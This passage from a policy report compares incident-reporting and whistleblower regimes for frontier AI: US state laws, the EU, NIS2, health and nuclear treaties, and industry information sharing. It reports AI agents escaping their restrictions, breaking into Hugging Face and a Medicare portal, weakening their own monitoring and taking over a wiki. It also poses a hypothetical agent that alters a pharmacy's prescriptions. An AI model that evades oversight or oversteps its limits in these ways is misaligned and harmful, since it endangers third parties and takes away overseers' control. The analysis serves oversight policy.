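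State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. Wiener has an obvious interest in saying so, but California officials did not claim that SB 53 had given warning of the attack either. A spokesperson said only that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

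An investigation has since revealed more than the reporting duty has. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. These figures come from one side in a lawsuit, and most of the 80 incidents may have been minor, but they give the first indication of how much can happen inside a single company without a report being required. Bonta sued under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, cited in the caption of the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, rather than under SB 53.

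Two days after the lawsuit, California's governor announced recommendations for changing the law (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). They would expand incident reporting, let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, and have independent testers check models throughout training and use. These changes will need legislation. OpenAI also asked in August for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, concludes that California will have to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

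### The federal government

No US federal law specifically requires developers to report AI incidents. Federal rules for some industries, such as banking, can require a report of a cyberattack, but whether they apply depends on the victim's business. A federal executive order set up a regime for frontier models, but the law firm Crowell & Moring describes it as voluntary.

The main federal initiative since the summer's incidents is an accord that President Trump signed with technology executives at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the other signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", have an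 independent external auditor assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump described the accord as "morally binding" and said that a committee of about ten people would oversee it.

The press accounts of the accord describe no duty to report incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the accord as internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Read the deal* (Rugaber et al., 2026) quotes Zuckerberg as saying that the controls include "detecting if there are any issues with the technology". On these descriptions, an auditor who found an unreported escape by an agent would tell the company's board, but the accord would not oblige the board to tell the government, other companies or the victim.

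The accord is therefore weaker on reporting than even the Paris Call, whose signatories at least recognise the value of sharing information with governments. But it includes Google, Meta and xAI, which did not sign the Call, and it acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". If Congress did so, it could add a reporting duty to the audits at little extra cost to the companies. Trump said on the same day that the government would not limit the development of AI, so strict legislation seems unlikely soon.

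The administration has also tried to limit the states' power to regulate AI. Under an executive order Trump issued in December 2025, states that don't comply risk losing federal broadband money, Government Technology reported. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. The threat doesn't seem to have worked so far. Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on 6 July, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.

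Under the state laws, a state can accept compliance with any future federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own reporting rules if the federal standards are at least roughly as strict. Illinois would accept only a standard that also requires independent audits. New York would accept a federal report, but the developer would have to send the state a copy at the same time. The accord could not serve as such a standard because it has no reporting requirement.

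### Signatories outside the EU

The United Kingdom has no law that requires developers to report AI incidents. Its AI Security Institute is among the most capable government testers of frontier models, but it works with developers by agreement and has no right to be told about incidents in their laboratories. It can observe incidents in its own tests, as it did when Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions. British cybersecurity law requires operators of essential services to report incidents. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would extend this duty to data centres and large IT contractors, with a first notice due within 24 hours and a full one within 72. A developer would be covered only if it also ran one of these services.

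Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no penalties and sets no deadline for reporting incidents. Under the act, the government can study cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and can issue guidance, and companies are expected to cooperate. Japan also led the G7 when the group began the Hiroshima process, under which companies can voluntarily publish accounts of how they manage risks, including how they handle incidents. These accounts describe a company's procedures and would not alert anyone to a recent breach.

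Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, would have required the company responsible for a high-impact system to notify a minister if the system caused material harm or was likely to. The duty to report likely harm would have covered many kinds of near miss. The AI Act covers none, and SB 53 covers only certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. Canada still has a privacy law that requires companies to report serious data breaches, and it has its own AI safety institute.

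Norway belongs to the European Economic Area and usually adopts the EU's single-market rules. Its government published a draft law in 2025 to bring in the AI Act, so Norway can adopt a complete reporting system instead of designing one. Bahrain and Sierra Leone don't appear to have any reporting rules for frontier models, and neither is home to a leading developer.

### Australia, China and South Korea

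Australia, which did not sign the Call, is planning an AI law. Its drafters can test the law against the Medicare breach, which was reported late. To cover such a case, the law would have to name an office that a foreign developer must notify and set a deadline. Existing Australian law on critical infrastructure does both, with deadlines of 12 hours for the most serious cyber incidents and 72 hours for others, but it requires the infrastructure's operator to report, not an overseas developer whose agent gains access.

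China has much shorter deadlines than any Western regime. Under national cybersecurity rules that took effect in November 2025, operators of critical information infrastructure must report a serious enough incident within one hour. Most other operators have four hours, and a fuller report is due within 30 days of the incident's resolution. The rules apply to anyone who runs a network in China, including developers of Chinese models. But they focus on damage to networks and data, so an agent that escaped its test without causing harm might not trigger them. Separate rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the authorities. That duty serves China's control of speech at least as much as safety, and it would be a poor model for the Paris signatories.

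South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, comes closer to early warning. Developers of models above a computing threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. This lets the ministry learn how a developer handles incidents in general. But the Act sets no deadline for reporting a particular incident, and its highest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000.

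### A worked example: 10 May 2027

A hypothetical developer in San Francisco has a turnover of several billion dollars and has signed the Code of Practice. Its newest model, trained with more than 10^26 operations, is on sale in all the places below. During an internal task, an agent running on that model gets past its restrictions and breaks into an online pharmacy with customers in France, Britain, Canada and Japan. It copies health records and changes some prescriptions. A customer in Lyon takes a double dose, faints and breaks a wrist. The pharmacy stops all deliveries, so nobody else is in danger. At 9 a.m. on Monday 10 May 2027, engineers from the two companies establish what happened.

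Because someone was injured, the developer's loss of control of a frontier model is a critical safety incident in the three states. In the EU it is a serious cybersecurity breach, which the Code gives the developer five days to report.

| Place | Who reports | To whom | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Developer | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 13 May, 9 a.m. |
| Illinois | Developer | State emergency agency and Attorney General | 13 May, 9 a.m. |
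| EU | Developer | AI Office | 15 May |
| California | Developer | Office of Emergency Services | 25 May |
| US federal government | Nobody | Nobody | No general duty |
| United Kingdom | Pharmacy | Data-protection regulator | 13 May |
| Canada | Pharmacy | Privacy commissioner | "As soon as feasible" |
| Japan | Pharmacy | Data-protection regulator | Within about 3 to 5 days, then a full report |

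The pharmacy must also notify the French data-protection regulator within 72 hours, and rules on medicines may require further reports.

If the developer sends each report on its deadline, California, where it has its headquarters and its engineers, will receive its report last, twelve days after Illinois. The developer could report to California on the first day, and a sensible developer would send the same report to everyone at once.

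In Britain, Canada and Japan, only the victim, the pharmacy, has to report, and only because the agent took personal data. The pharmacy can describe which records it lost, but it probably can't explain how the agent got past the developer's restrictions or whether other agents are doing the same elsewhere. If the agent had changed the prescriptions without reading or altering any customer's data, regulators in these three countries might have received no report. That is hard to imagine in a pharmacy, but an agent could easily disrupt a factory without touching personal data.

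Small changes to the facts would change which reports are due and when. Without the broken wrist, the three state reports would not be required unless the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The report to the AI Office would still be due. If an engineer had seen the agent's activity on the pharmacy's servers on Friday morning, together with a complaint about the injury, New York and Illinois could argue that the developer already had grounds for a reasonable belief. Its 72 hours would then have run out on Monday, at about the time the engineers were still comparing notes.

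New York might not be entitled to a report if the model were unreleased. The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it would not cover a model that existed only on servers in California and Texas. This gap could matter because the Hugging Face attack mainly involved an unreleased model.

### What signatories without a law can strengthen

The Paris Call plans to strengthen "existing reporting arrangements", but the countries where this could help most have the least to build on. Britain, Canada and Japan do have arrangements for reporting cyberattacks and lost data, with staff who receive notices around the clock. Regulators could extend these to AI incidents by adding three questions to the forms that victims already fill in: whether an AI system carried out the attack, which model it ran on, and who developed the model. Victims often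 won't know the answers, as Hugging Face didn't in July, but even a few partial answers might show that the same model was involved in several break-ins.

Reports from developers would be more useful, and the governments could borrow New York's rule on copies to get them. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the Call and accepted the EU Code's deadlines. Britain, Canada and Japan could each name one office and ask these companies to send it a copy of any incident report that affects people in that country, on the same day they send the report to the AI Office or an American state. This would need no new definition, no new deadline and, at first, no legislation. The companies might insist that the governments promise confidentiality, because Illinois's exemption from disclosure does not cover a copy held in London.

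Copying only works for reports that companies already have to write, so weakened monitoring and most near misses would still go unreported. For those, the three governments would have to rely on their AI institutes' relationships with developers, or pass a law. Canada has the easiest start on a law, because it has already drafted a reporting duty that applies when harm is likely.

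## Warnings between governments and between companies

Other governments would learn what has happened from copies of incident reports, but the copies may arrive too late to help anyone. A report informs an authority about an event, while a warning reaches people who can still act, such as the operators of a system with the same flaw. One message can serve both purposes. An authority may use a report as evidence, so it should be complete and accurate, and a delay of a few days usually does no harm. A warning can be incomplete and even partly wrong, as long as it arrives in time and the recipients can tell from it what to do.

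The reporting laws in Europe and the United States mostly produce reports rather than warnings. If a developer tells the AI Office that thieves have copied a model's weights, the Office has no duty to warn other developers, who may be the next targets.

The Paris Call uses the term "rapid alert systems" for ways of spreading warnings. The EU has run one for food since 1979. If inspectors in one country find salmonella in a batch of chicken, their national contact point fills in a standard form, the Commission checks it and passes it to the other members, and shops there can withdraw the batch. An AI version would need an office in each country that always answers, an agreed trigger for alerts, a standard form, and a rule about who may see the alerts.

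The signatories settle none of this in the text from the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and they leave open whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help. Such a mechanism would presumably connect the national offices, and could range from a shared list of phone numbers to an international organisation with its own staff. The idea is older than the Call. The Future Society (2026) describes closed-door talks at its seventh Athens Roundtable about the institutions that countries would need to prepare for serious AI incidents.

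### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without a public model's usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service's server without an account or password. It read parts of the site's internal files and settings, retrieved public and non-public data, and left a small test file on the server. The harm was slight. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said the data were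 aggregated medical statistics and that the agent had not reached any individual's records, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

Published accounts give three dates for the breach. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives 18 July, almost certainly by mistake, because OpenAI's statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), places the events in June. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave 18 June, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reported, while the released documents point to 19 June. Both June dates are right, because the agent got in between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

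The rest of the sequence is clearer. The table uses Australian time and draws on the documents and the Guardian's reporting, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

| Date | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
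| 11 September | Staff see the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | The public learns of the breach | 97 |

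OpenAI did not know about the breach for most of the first 54 days. It found the activity only when it reviewed old training and evaluation runs after the attack on Hugging Face. A notification law would not have shortened this period, though better monitoring might have.

The next 29 days are harder to excuse. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and then tell the agencies everything at once, but admitted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Services Australia needed a warning while the company was still preparing its report. Two sentences on 13 August, naming the portal and the flaw, would have let the agency close a hole that anyone else could have used in the meantime. Marles said that when he met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, Altman did not mention the breach.

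The nine-day delay after the email was on Australia's side. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and the message then moved up through the agency over a weekend. Officials had no reason to expect an email to that inbox to be about a foreign company's AI system. A named contact point with someone on duty would have removed most of this delay at very little cost.

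All three of the Call's routes could have been of some use, but at different times. Only the route from companies to governments could have helped Services Australia, because no government seems to have known about the breach before OpenAI's email. From 15 September, Australia could have warned other governments that an agent that was refused data at one official site had hacked into the next one, and that public statistics portals were worth checking. Australia did not order its own departments to review outdated systems until late September, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

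If OpenAI had told its competitors in mid-August what it was finding in its old runs, they would have had a reason to search their own. Anthropic did not discover its false tip to the Philadelphia police until late September, and an earlier search might have found it.

Australia has not signed the Call, so even the Call's loose promises did not apply to it. Under PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the government's review of the case covered reporting thresholds, pathways and the notification duties of AI firms. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), by 10 November the government had accepted all 18 recommendations, under which officials would consider time limits for reporting but firms would have no new duty to report. Any such duty would have to come from the AI law planned for 2027.

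Governments already issue joint warnings about AI in general terms. Four days after the breach, Australia's cyber agency co-signed one about AI-powered attacks, as Insurance Business' *Australia's spy agency co-signs an urgent AI cyber warning* (2026) reported. Departments can learn from such general advice that they should patch their systems, but not that an agent has just found a way into one.

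### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither country signed the Paris Call, so the channel is separate from anything the signatories may build.

The most obvious use of a warning between governments is to prevent a misunderstanding. Suppose an agent escapes from a test in California and breaks into a hospital network in Shanghai. This would look to the hospital's engineers like an attack from American servers, and the Chinese government might retaliate. The American government could call to explain that the agent had escaped and that its developer was shutting it down, and to share the addresses it was using. This would help the hospital and lower the risk of a crisis.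 The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1971, to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear detonation.

A nuclear detonation is unmistakable, but it is unclear which AI incidents would justify using the new channel, or how soon a government should use it. The US government would also have to know about the escape, and no federal law requires an American developer to report one. Even then, the other government might not answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

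Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The Paris signatories will learn of any warning sent through the channel only if one of the two governments decides to tell them.

### What health law requires

Countries have had to warn one another about outbreaks for much longer. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, in their current form since 2007, bind 196 countries. They work roughly as follows:

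1. Every country keeps a national focal point, an office that the WHO can reach at any hour.
2. When local officials report an urgent event, the national authorities have 48 hours to assess it. They ask whether its impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade.
3. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours. For a few diseases, such as smallpox and a new type of human influenza, a single case is enough.
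4. The WHO can also pick up an outbreak from other sources, such as the news. It then asks the country to verify the information, and the country has 24 hours to give a first reply.
5. The WHO passes on what other countries need to protect themselves. In the gravest cases its director-general declares an international emergency, on the advice of an expert committee.

An incident can require notification without proof of serious harm. The Medicare breach would get a no on serious impact but a yes on "unusual or unexpected". It would also get a yes on international spread, because an American company's agent had entered an Australian government system and could have tried the same elsewhere. Two yeses would have required notification within a day of the assessment. The incident in which agents weakened their own monitoring would probably get only one yes, for being unexpected, unless assessors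 counted the chance that other companies' agents would do the same.

Compliance is uneven, partly because the regulations have no penalties. The WHO's office in China learned of the first Covid-19 cases on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The office asked the Chinese government to verify the cases the next day and received information on 3 January. The third step therefore failed, and the fourth worked somewhat late.

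Reporting a danger early can also harm the country or company that reports it. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, within days of identifying it. Dozens of countries promptly restricted flights from southern Africa, against the WHO's advice. The regulations tell countries to keep travel restrictions proportionate, but they provide no compensation to a country that reports honestly when others ignore this rule. An AI developer that warns early could similarly lose customers, face lawsuits or receive a government order to withdraw a model.

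### What nuclear law requires

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident was a response to the Soviet Union's failure to warn other countries about Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government said nothing until 28 April, after detectors at a Swedish power station had picked up the fallout. States adopted the convention that September, and it entered into force a month later.

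Under the convention, a state must give notice if an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and matter for another state's safety. It must notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the countries that could be affected, which it can notify directly or through the IAEA. It reports what happened, when, and exactly where. It then supplies the information others need to protect people, including the probable cause, the quantity and height of the release, the weather, and how the material is likely to travel. The IAEA passes the information on to its members and to other parties. Each state must name a contact point, and the IAEA keeps one open around the clock.

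The convention's deadline is "forthwith", which is hardly more precise than the Paris Call's "timely". But the convention makes it an obligation, and the surrounding terms are all specific.

Serious accidents are rare, so there is little evidence of whether countries comply with the convention. Japan informed the IAEA about Fukushima on 11 March 2011, the day of the tsunami, although other governments later complained about how little they were told. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. French scientists traced its probable origin to an area between the Volga and the Urals, but Russia denied that any of its plants was responsible, and no country gave notice. The levels in Europe were harmless, so Russia could have argued that the convention did not apply even if the material was its own.

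In both fields, outsiders can sometimes detect an incident that a country hasn't reported, because fallout and viruses cross borders and other laboratories can identify their traces. The signs of an AI control incident are mostly in the developer's own transcripts. If the agents at OpenAI had never left the company's systems, no foreign laboratory could have detected them.

Nuclear regulators also know what happens in the plants they license, while governments learn about frontier models largely from the companies that develop them. Governments would therefore have few warnings to share under a treaty unless each could require its developers to report incidents. Britain, Canada, Japan and the US government generally cannot require this.

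### National response teams and NIS2

The existing arrangements the signatories name are in cybersecurity. In November 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet, and administrators had no common place to ask what was happening. The US government responded by funding a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Most countries now have a national computer security incident response team, or CSIRT, such as France's CERT-FR. These teams take in reports of attacks, help victims and tell others what to look for.

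The most useful part of a CSIRT's warning is often a list of "indicators of compromise", which are technical traces such as the internet address an attack came from or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. A hospital can load the list into its security software and check within minutes whether the same attacker has been in its systems. CSIRTs mark each message with a colour that shows how far the recipient may share it, from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone). AI companies that worry about confidentiality could use the same labels from the first day.

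The EU's NIS2 directive makes such reports compulsory for medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, banking and cloud computing. They report a "significant" incident in stages:

| Stage | Due | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Whether somebody may have caused it unlawfully or maliciously, and whether it could affect other countries |
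| Notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | A first view of severity and impact, with indicators of compromise if available |
| Final report | One month after the notification | A detailed description, the likely root cause, the countermeasures and any effects abroad |

Because the stages separate the warning from the report, the organisation has to report little more on the first day than that something has happened, and it can take a month to explain the causes. If OpenAI had been under such a duty in August, it could not have held back the news of the Medicare flaw until its account was complete. The CSIRT should send initial feedback within 24 hours of the early warning if it can. If other member states are affected, the CSIRT informs them and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

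NIS2 also counts an incident as significant if it is merely capable of causing severe disruption or considerable damage, and it lets organisations report near misses voluntarily. On both points it is closer to the Paris Call's wording than the AI Act is.

France, which hosted the Call, has been slow to adopt the directive. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to pass the necessary laws. The French Senate approved a bill in March 2025, but in mid-October 2026, two years after the deadline, it still awaited debate in the National Assembly. French companies therefore did not yet have all the duties the EU had agreed, and the cybersecurity arrangements that the signatories planned to build on were incomplete in France.

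Cybersecurity is still a natural model. *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025), a report for the Paris Peace Forum, proposed it as a blueprint for AI more than a year before the Call. The model fits a break-in such as the one at Hugging Face very well. The victim had records of the attacker's actions, and there was a malicious dataset that others could look for, stolen credentials to cancel and a flaw to repair. A CSIRT would know what to do with each of these, whether the attacker was a person or an AI agent.

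A control incident gives a CSIRT much less to work with. When OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring, there was no intruder to trace and no hostile address to block. Other developers would have wanted to know what instruction the agents had received, how they had interpreted it, which permission let them change the monitor, and how staff noticed. Understanding those details requires knowledge of how developers train and test models, and people with that knowledge are more likely to work at an AI security institute than at a CSIRT.

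NIS2 also puts the duty to report on the organisation whose systems or services are affected. The directive's list of sectors does not include AI developers as such, but a developer that also provides cloud services may be covered. The signatories could use their CSIRTs for break-ins by agents. For control incidents, they would do better to make the AI institutes the contact points and have them call the CSIRT whenever an agent has reached someone else's computers.

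### What AI companies tell one another

The main arrangement between developers is the information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The members exchange information on exploitable flaws, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. The exchange is limited to risks to national security and public safety, such as weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks, a scope that the Future of Life Institute described as narrow.

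Only three of these six companies signed the Paris Call. The agreement includes Google and Meta, which did not sign the Call, but leaves out Mistral AI, Cohere and Hugging Face, which did. Hugging Face's absence is unfortunate, because a warning exchanged only among model developers would not have reached the victim of the July attack.

It isn't clear how much the members tell one another. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used. The takeover of the German wiki by OpenAI's agents is a good example of what members should report to one another. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that the events there closely resembled those that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI confirmed them only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks.

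The agreement might not have required a warning even if OpenAI had wanted to follow it strictly. Agents filling an abandoned wiki with posts do not look much like a threat to national security, and nobody had tampered with the model. The closest category is exploitable flaws, because the agents had got around their isolation, but an engineer could easily have seen the incident as a curiosity. OpenAI said afterwards that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misaligned behaviour in training, evaluation and deployment, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

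A company's lawyers often raise competition law first. Both EU and American law forbid competitors to coordinate in ways that restrict competition, and exchanging sensitive commercial information can by itself break the EU's rules. The risk depends on what the companies discuss. A warning that agents can reach one another through a shared package store is technical and contains nothing about prices or products. If the same companies told each other when they planned to release their next models, or agreed to delay release until everyone had fixed the flaw, a competition authority might treat them as a cartel even if they had good reasons.

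Purely technical exchanges have fairly solid antitrust protection in the United States. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A 2015 law exempted such sharing between companies from antitrust law, though the law is temporary and Congress has had to extend it. Both were written with hacking and software flaws in mind, so a warning that a model deceives its evaluators may not count as information about a cyber threat. Developers would be safer with guidance that explicitly covers AI control incidents, which the Paris signatories could issue within their own jurisdictions without waiting for a new mechanism.

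Commercial secrecy is the harder obstacle to overcome. To explain a control incident properly, a developer may have to reveal how it trains its agents, what tools they have and what its unreleased model can do. Warnings in the Forum's category of dangerous capabilities are the most sensitive, because they show rivals that a new capability is possible. Sending a warning therefore puts a company at a disadvantage and mostly benefits its competitors.

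Banks faced the same problem with cyberattacks. Since 1999 they have exchanged warnings through a common centre, FS-ISAC, to which members can submit information anonymously. Anonymity would work less well for AI, since there are so few frontier developers that a detailed description often identifies the sender. But a neutral body could still remove details the recipients don't need. "Check whether your agents can write to shared package stores" would have been a useful warning in June, and would have revealed very little about the model involved.

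### The cryptography warning of December 2026

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* appeared on 5 December 2026. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before telling the public, and the warning then spread to other governments and to network operators.

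On 2 December, three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to newer post-quantum standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. The US government also briefed Britain. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the British cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, though it saw no immediate threat. In their statement, the companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, and they brought their own switch to the new standards forward to the first half of 2027.

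None of the laws on AI incidents required any of this. No system had malfunctioned, no agent had escaped and nobody had suffered harm, so the discovery was neither a serious incident under the AI Act nor a critical safety incident under the state laws. It fits the Paris Call's "material precursor signals of serious harm", though, probably better than any other event of the year. Warnings about it also followed the Call's routes from companies to a government and from one government to another. The two competitors must also have talked to each other, at the latest while drafting their joint statement.

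The warning worked as well as it did partly because a remedy already existed. The companies could tell everyone to adopt standards that the US government had published in 2024, and they didn't have to explain how to break the old ones. Control incidents seldom have such a ready remedy. If a developer found that its agents could reliably deceive their monitors, it could warn its competitors, but it would have no finished replacement to recommend.

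Secrecy also caused problems. Operators who don't know which algorithms are weak can't decide which systems to change first, and rumours spread without official details. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance. This reassurance came from a newspaper, not from anyone responsible for the warning.

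The Paris Call was less than four weeks old, and there is no sign that anyone used it. The two companies went to the US government, which had not signed the Call, and it briefed one of its closest intelligence partners. Canada belongs to the same intelligence alliance and may have heard in the same way. It is unclear whether the US briefed France, Japan or the other signatories before the public statement. Under the Call, a government outside the alliance had no office to contact and no right to an answer.

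## Protected channels for whistleblowers

Reporting laws and warning systems mostly depend on a company finding an incident in its own records and judging that it qualifies. An employee who disagrees has no say in the report.

Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to a letter that twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives sent to Sam Altman on 29 October. The signatories, who are critics of the company, relied on the New York Times for the story and added that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter. No incident-reporting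 law would have brought the warnings to a regulator, because poor monitoring is an ongoing condition rather than an incident.

Employees can add information even where companies report well. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife in the United States, in which air traffic staff submitted 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. Those reports were routine and nobody objected to them, so the staff took less risk than an employee who contradicts an employer.

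Whistleblowers can raise a concern internally, with a manager, a board or a company hotline; officially, with a regulator, the police or a legislature; or publicly, by going to journalists or publishing the information themselves. Laws tend to protect public disclosure least because it cannot be taken back, whereas a regulator can check the claim and keep the information confidential.

### The promise in the Paris Call

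In the text from the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, policy makers "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" for whistleblowers. The recipient of a confidential report may know the whistleblower's name and keep it secret, so a confidential channel is not necessarily anonymous. In a team of ten people, the details of a concern may reveal who raised it anyway.

The channels are for "employees and other relevant stakeholders". This is broad enough to include contractors, former staff and outside evaluators, though a government could use "relevant" to exclude some of them. The concerns must be about "systemic risks", which the signatories do not define. In the AI Act, the term means roughly large-scale harm from the most capable models to health, safety, security, rights or society. Under that definition, a whistleblower could report a danger that breaks no law, but perhaps not a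 breach that affects only a few customers. The "reasonable grounds" condition should protect people who turn out to be wrong, as long as they had good reason for their belief.

The most demanding part of the commitment is the phrase "without fear of legal or professional retaliation". Professional retaliation includes dismissal and demotion, and legal retaliation presumably includes a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement. A secure inbox prevents neither, so a government that has no law limiting what employers can do would need to pass one to keep this promise. The signatories did not say who would run the channels, when they would open, or whether anyone would have to investigate the reports.

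Developers promised less, and only "recognize the importance" of reporting lines that protect "internal researchers", a phrase that leaves out contractors and arguably also engineers and lawyers. Yet employees usually try internal channels first, according to *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 appeal for firms to publish their whistleblowing policies. At the time, OpenAI was the only major developer with a public policy. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral had none. Some may have published one since, but the Paris Call doesn't ask developers to do so.

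### Protection in the EU

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87*). Protection against retaliation for reporting such breaches began on 2 August 2026, the date the Commission had given (Law Society of Ireland, *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, 2025). The omnibus that postponed the rules for high-risk systems does not appear to have changed that date. But the directive works through national laws, and Koivula and Koch warn in a guide for people in the AI industry that some member states may be slow to add the AI Act to theirs.

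The directive protects almost anyone who learned of a breach through work, including job applicants, suppliers, shareholders and former staff. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation because of the report. A whistleblower can report to the company, the authorities or both. A company with at least 50 employees must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

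The directive protects whistleblowers who go public only as a last resort, if an earlier report led to no adequate action, if there is an imminent danger to the public, or if they reasonably fear retaliation or collusion by the authorities. In a dispute, the employer has to prove that a dismissal had nothing to do with the report. If it can't, the whistleblower can get the job back with full back pay.

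The AI Office opened its own channel in November 2025. People with a professional link to a developer can use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* to send documents anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Outsiders have to use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires their names. Koivula and Koch expect the strongest protection to come from reporting to a national authority, which can refer the case to Brussels. An employee therefore has to choose between the AI Office, which knows most about frontier models, and a national authority, whose procedures best protect the employee's job.

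### Protection in the United States

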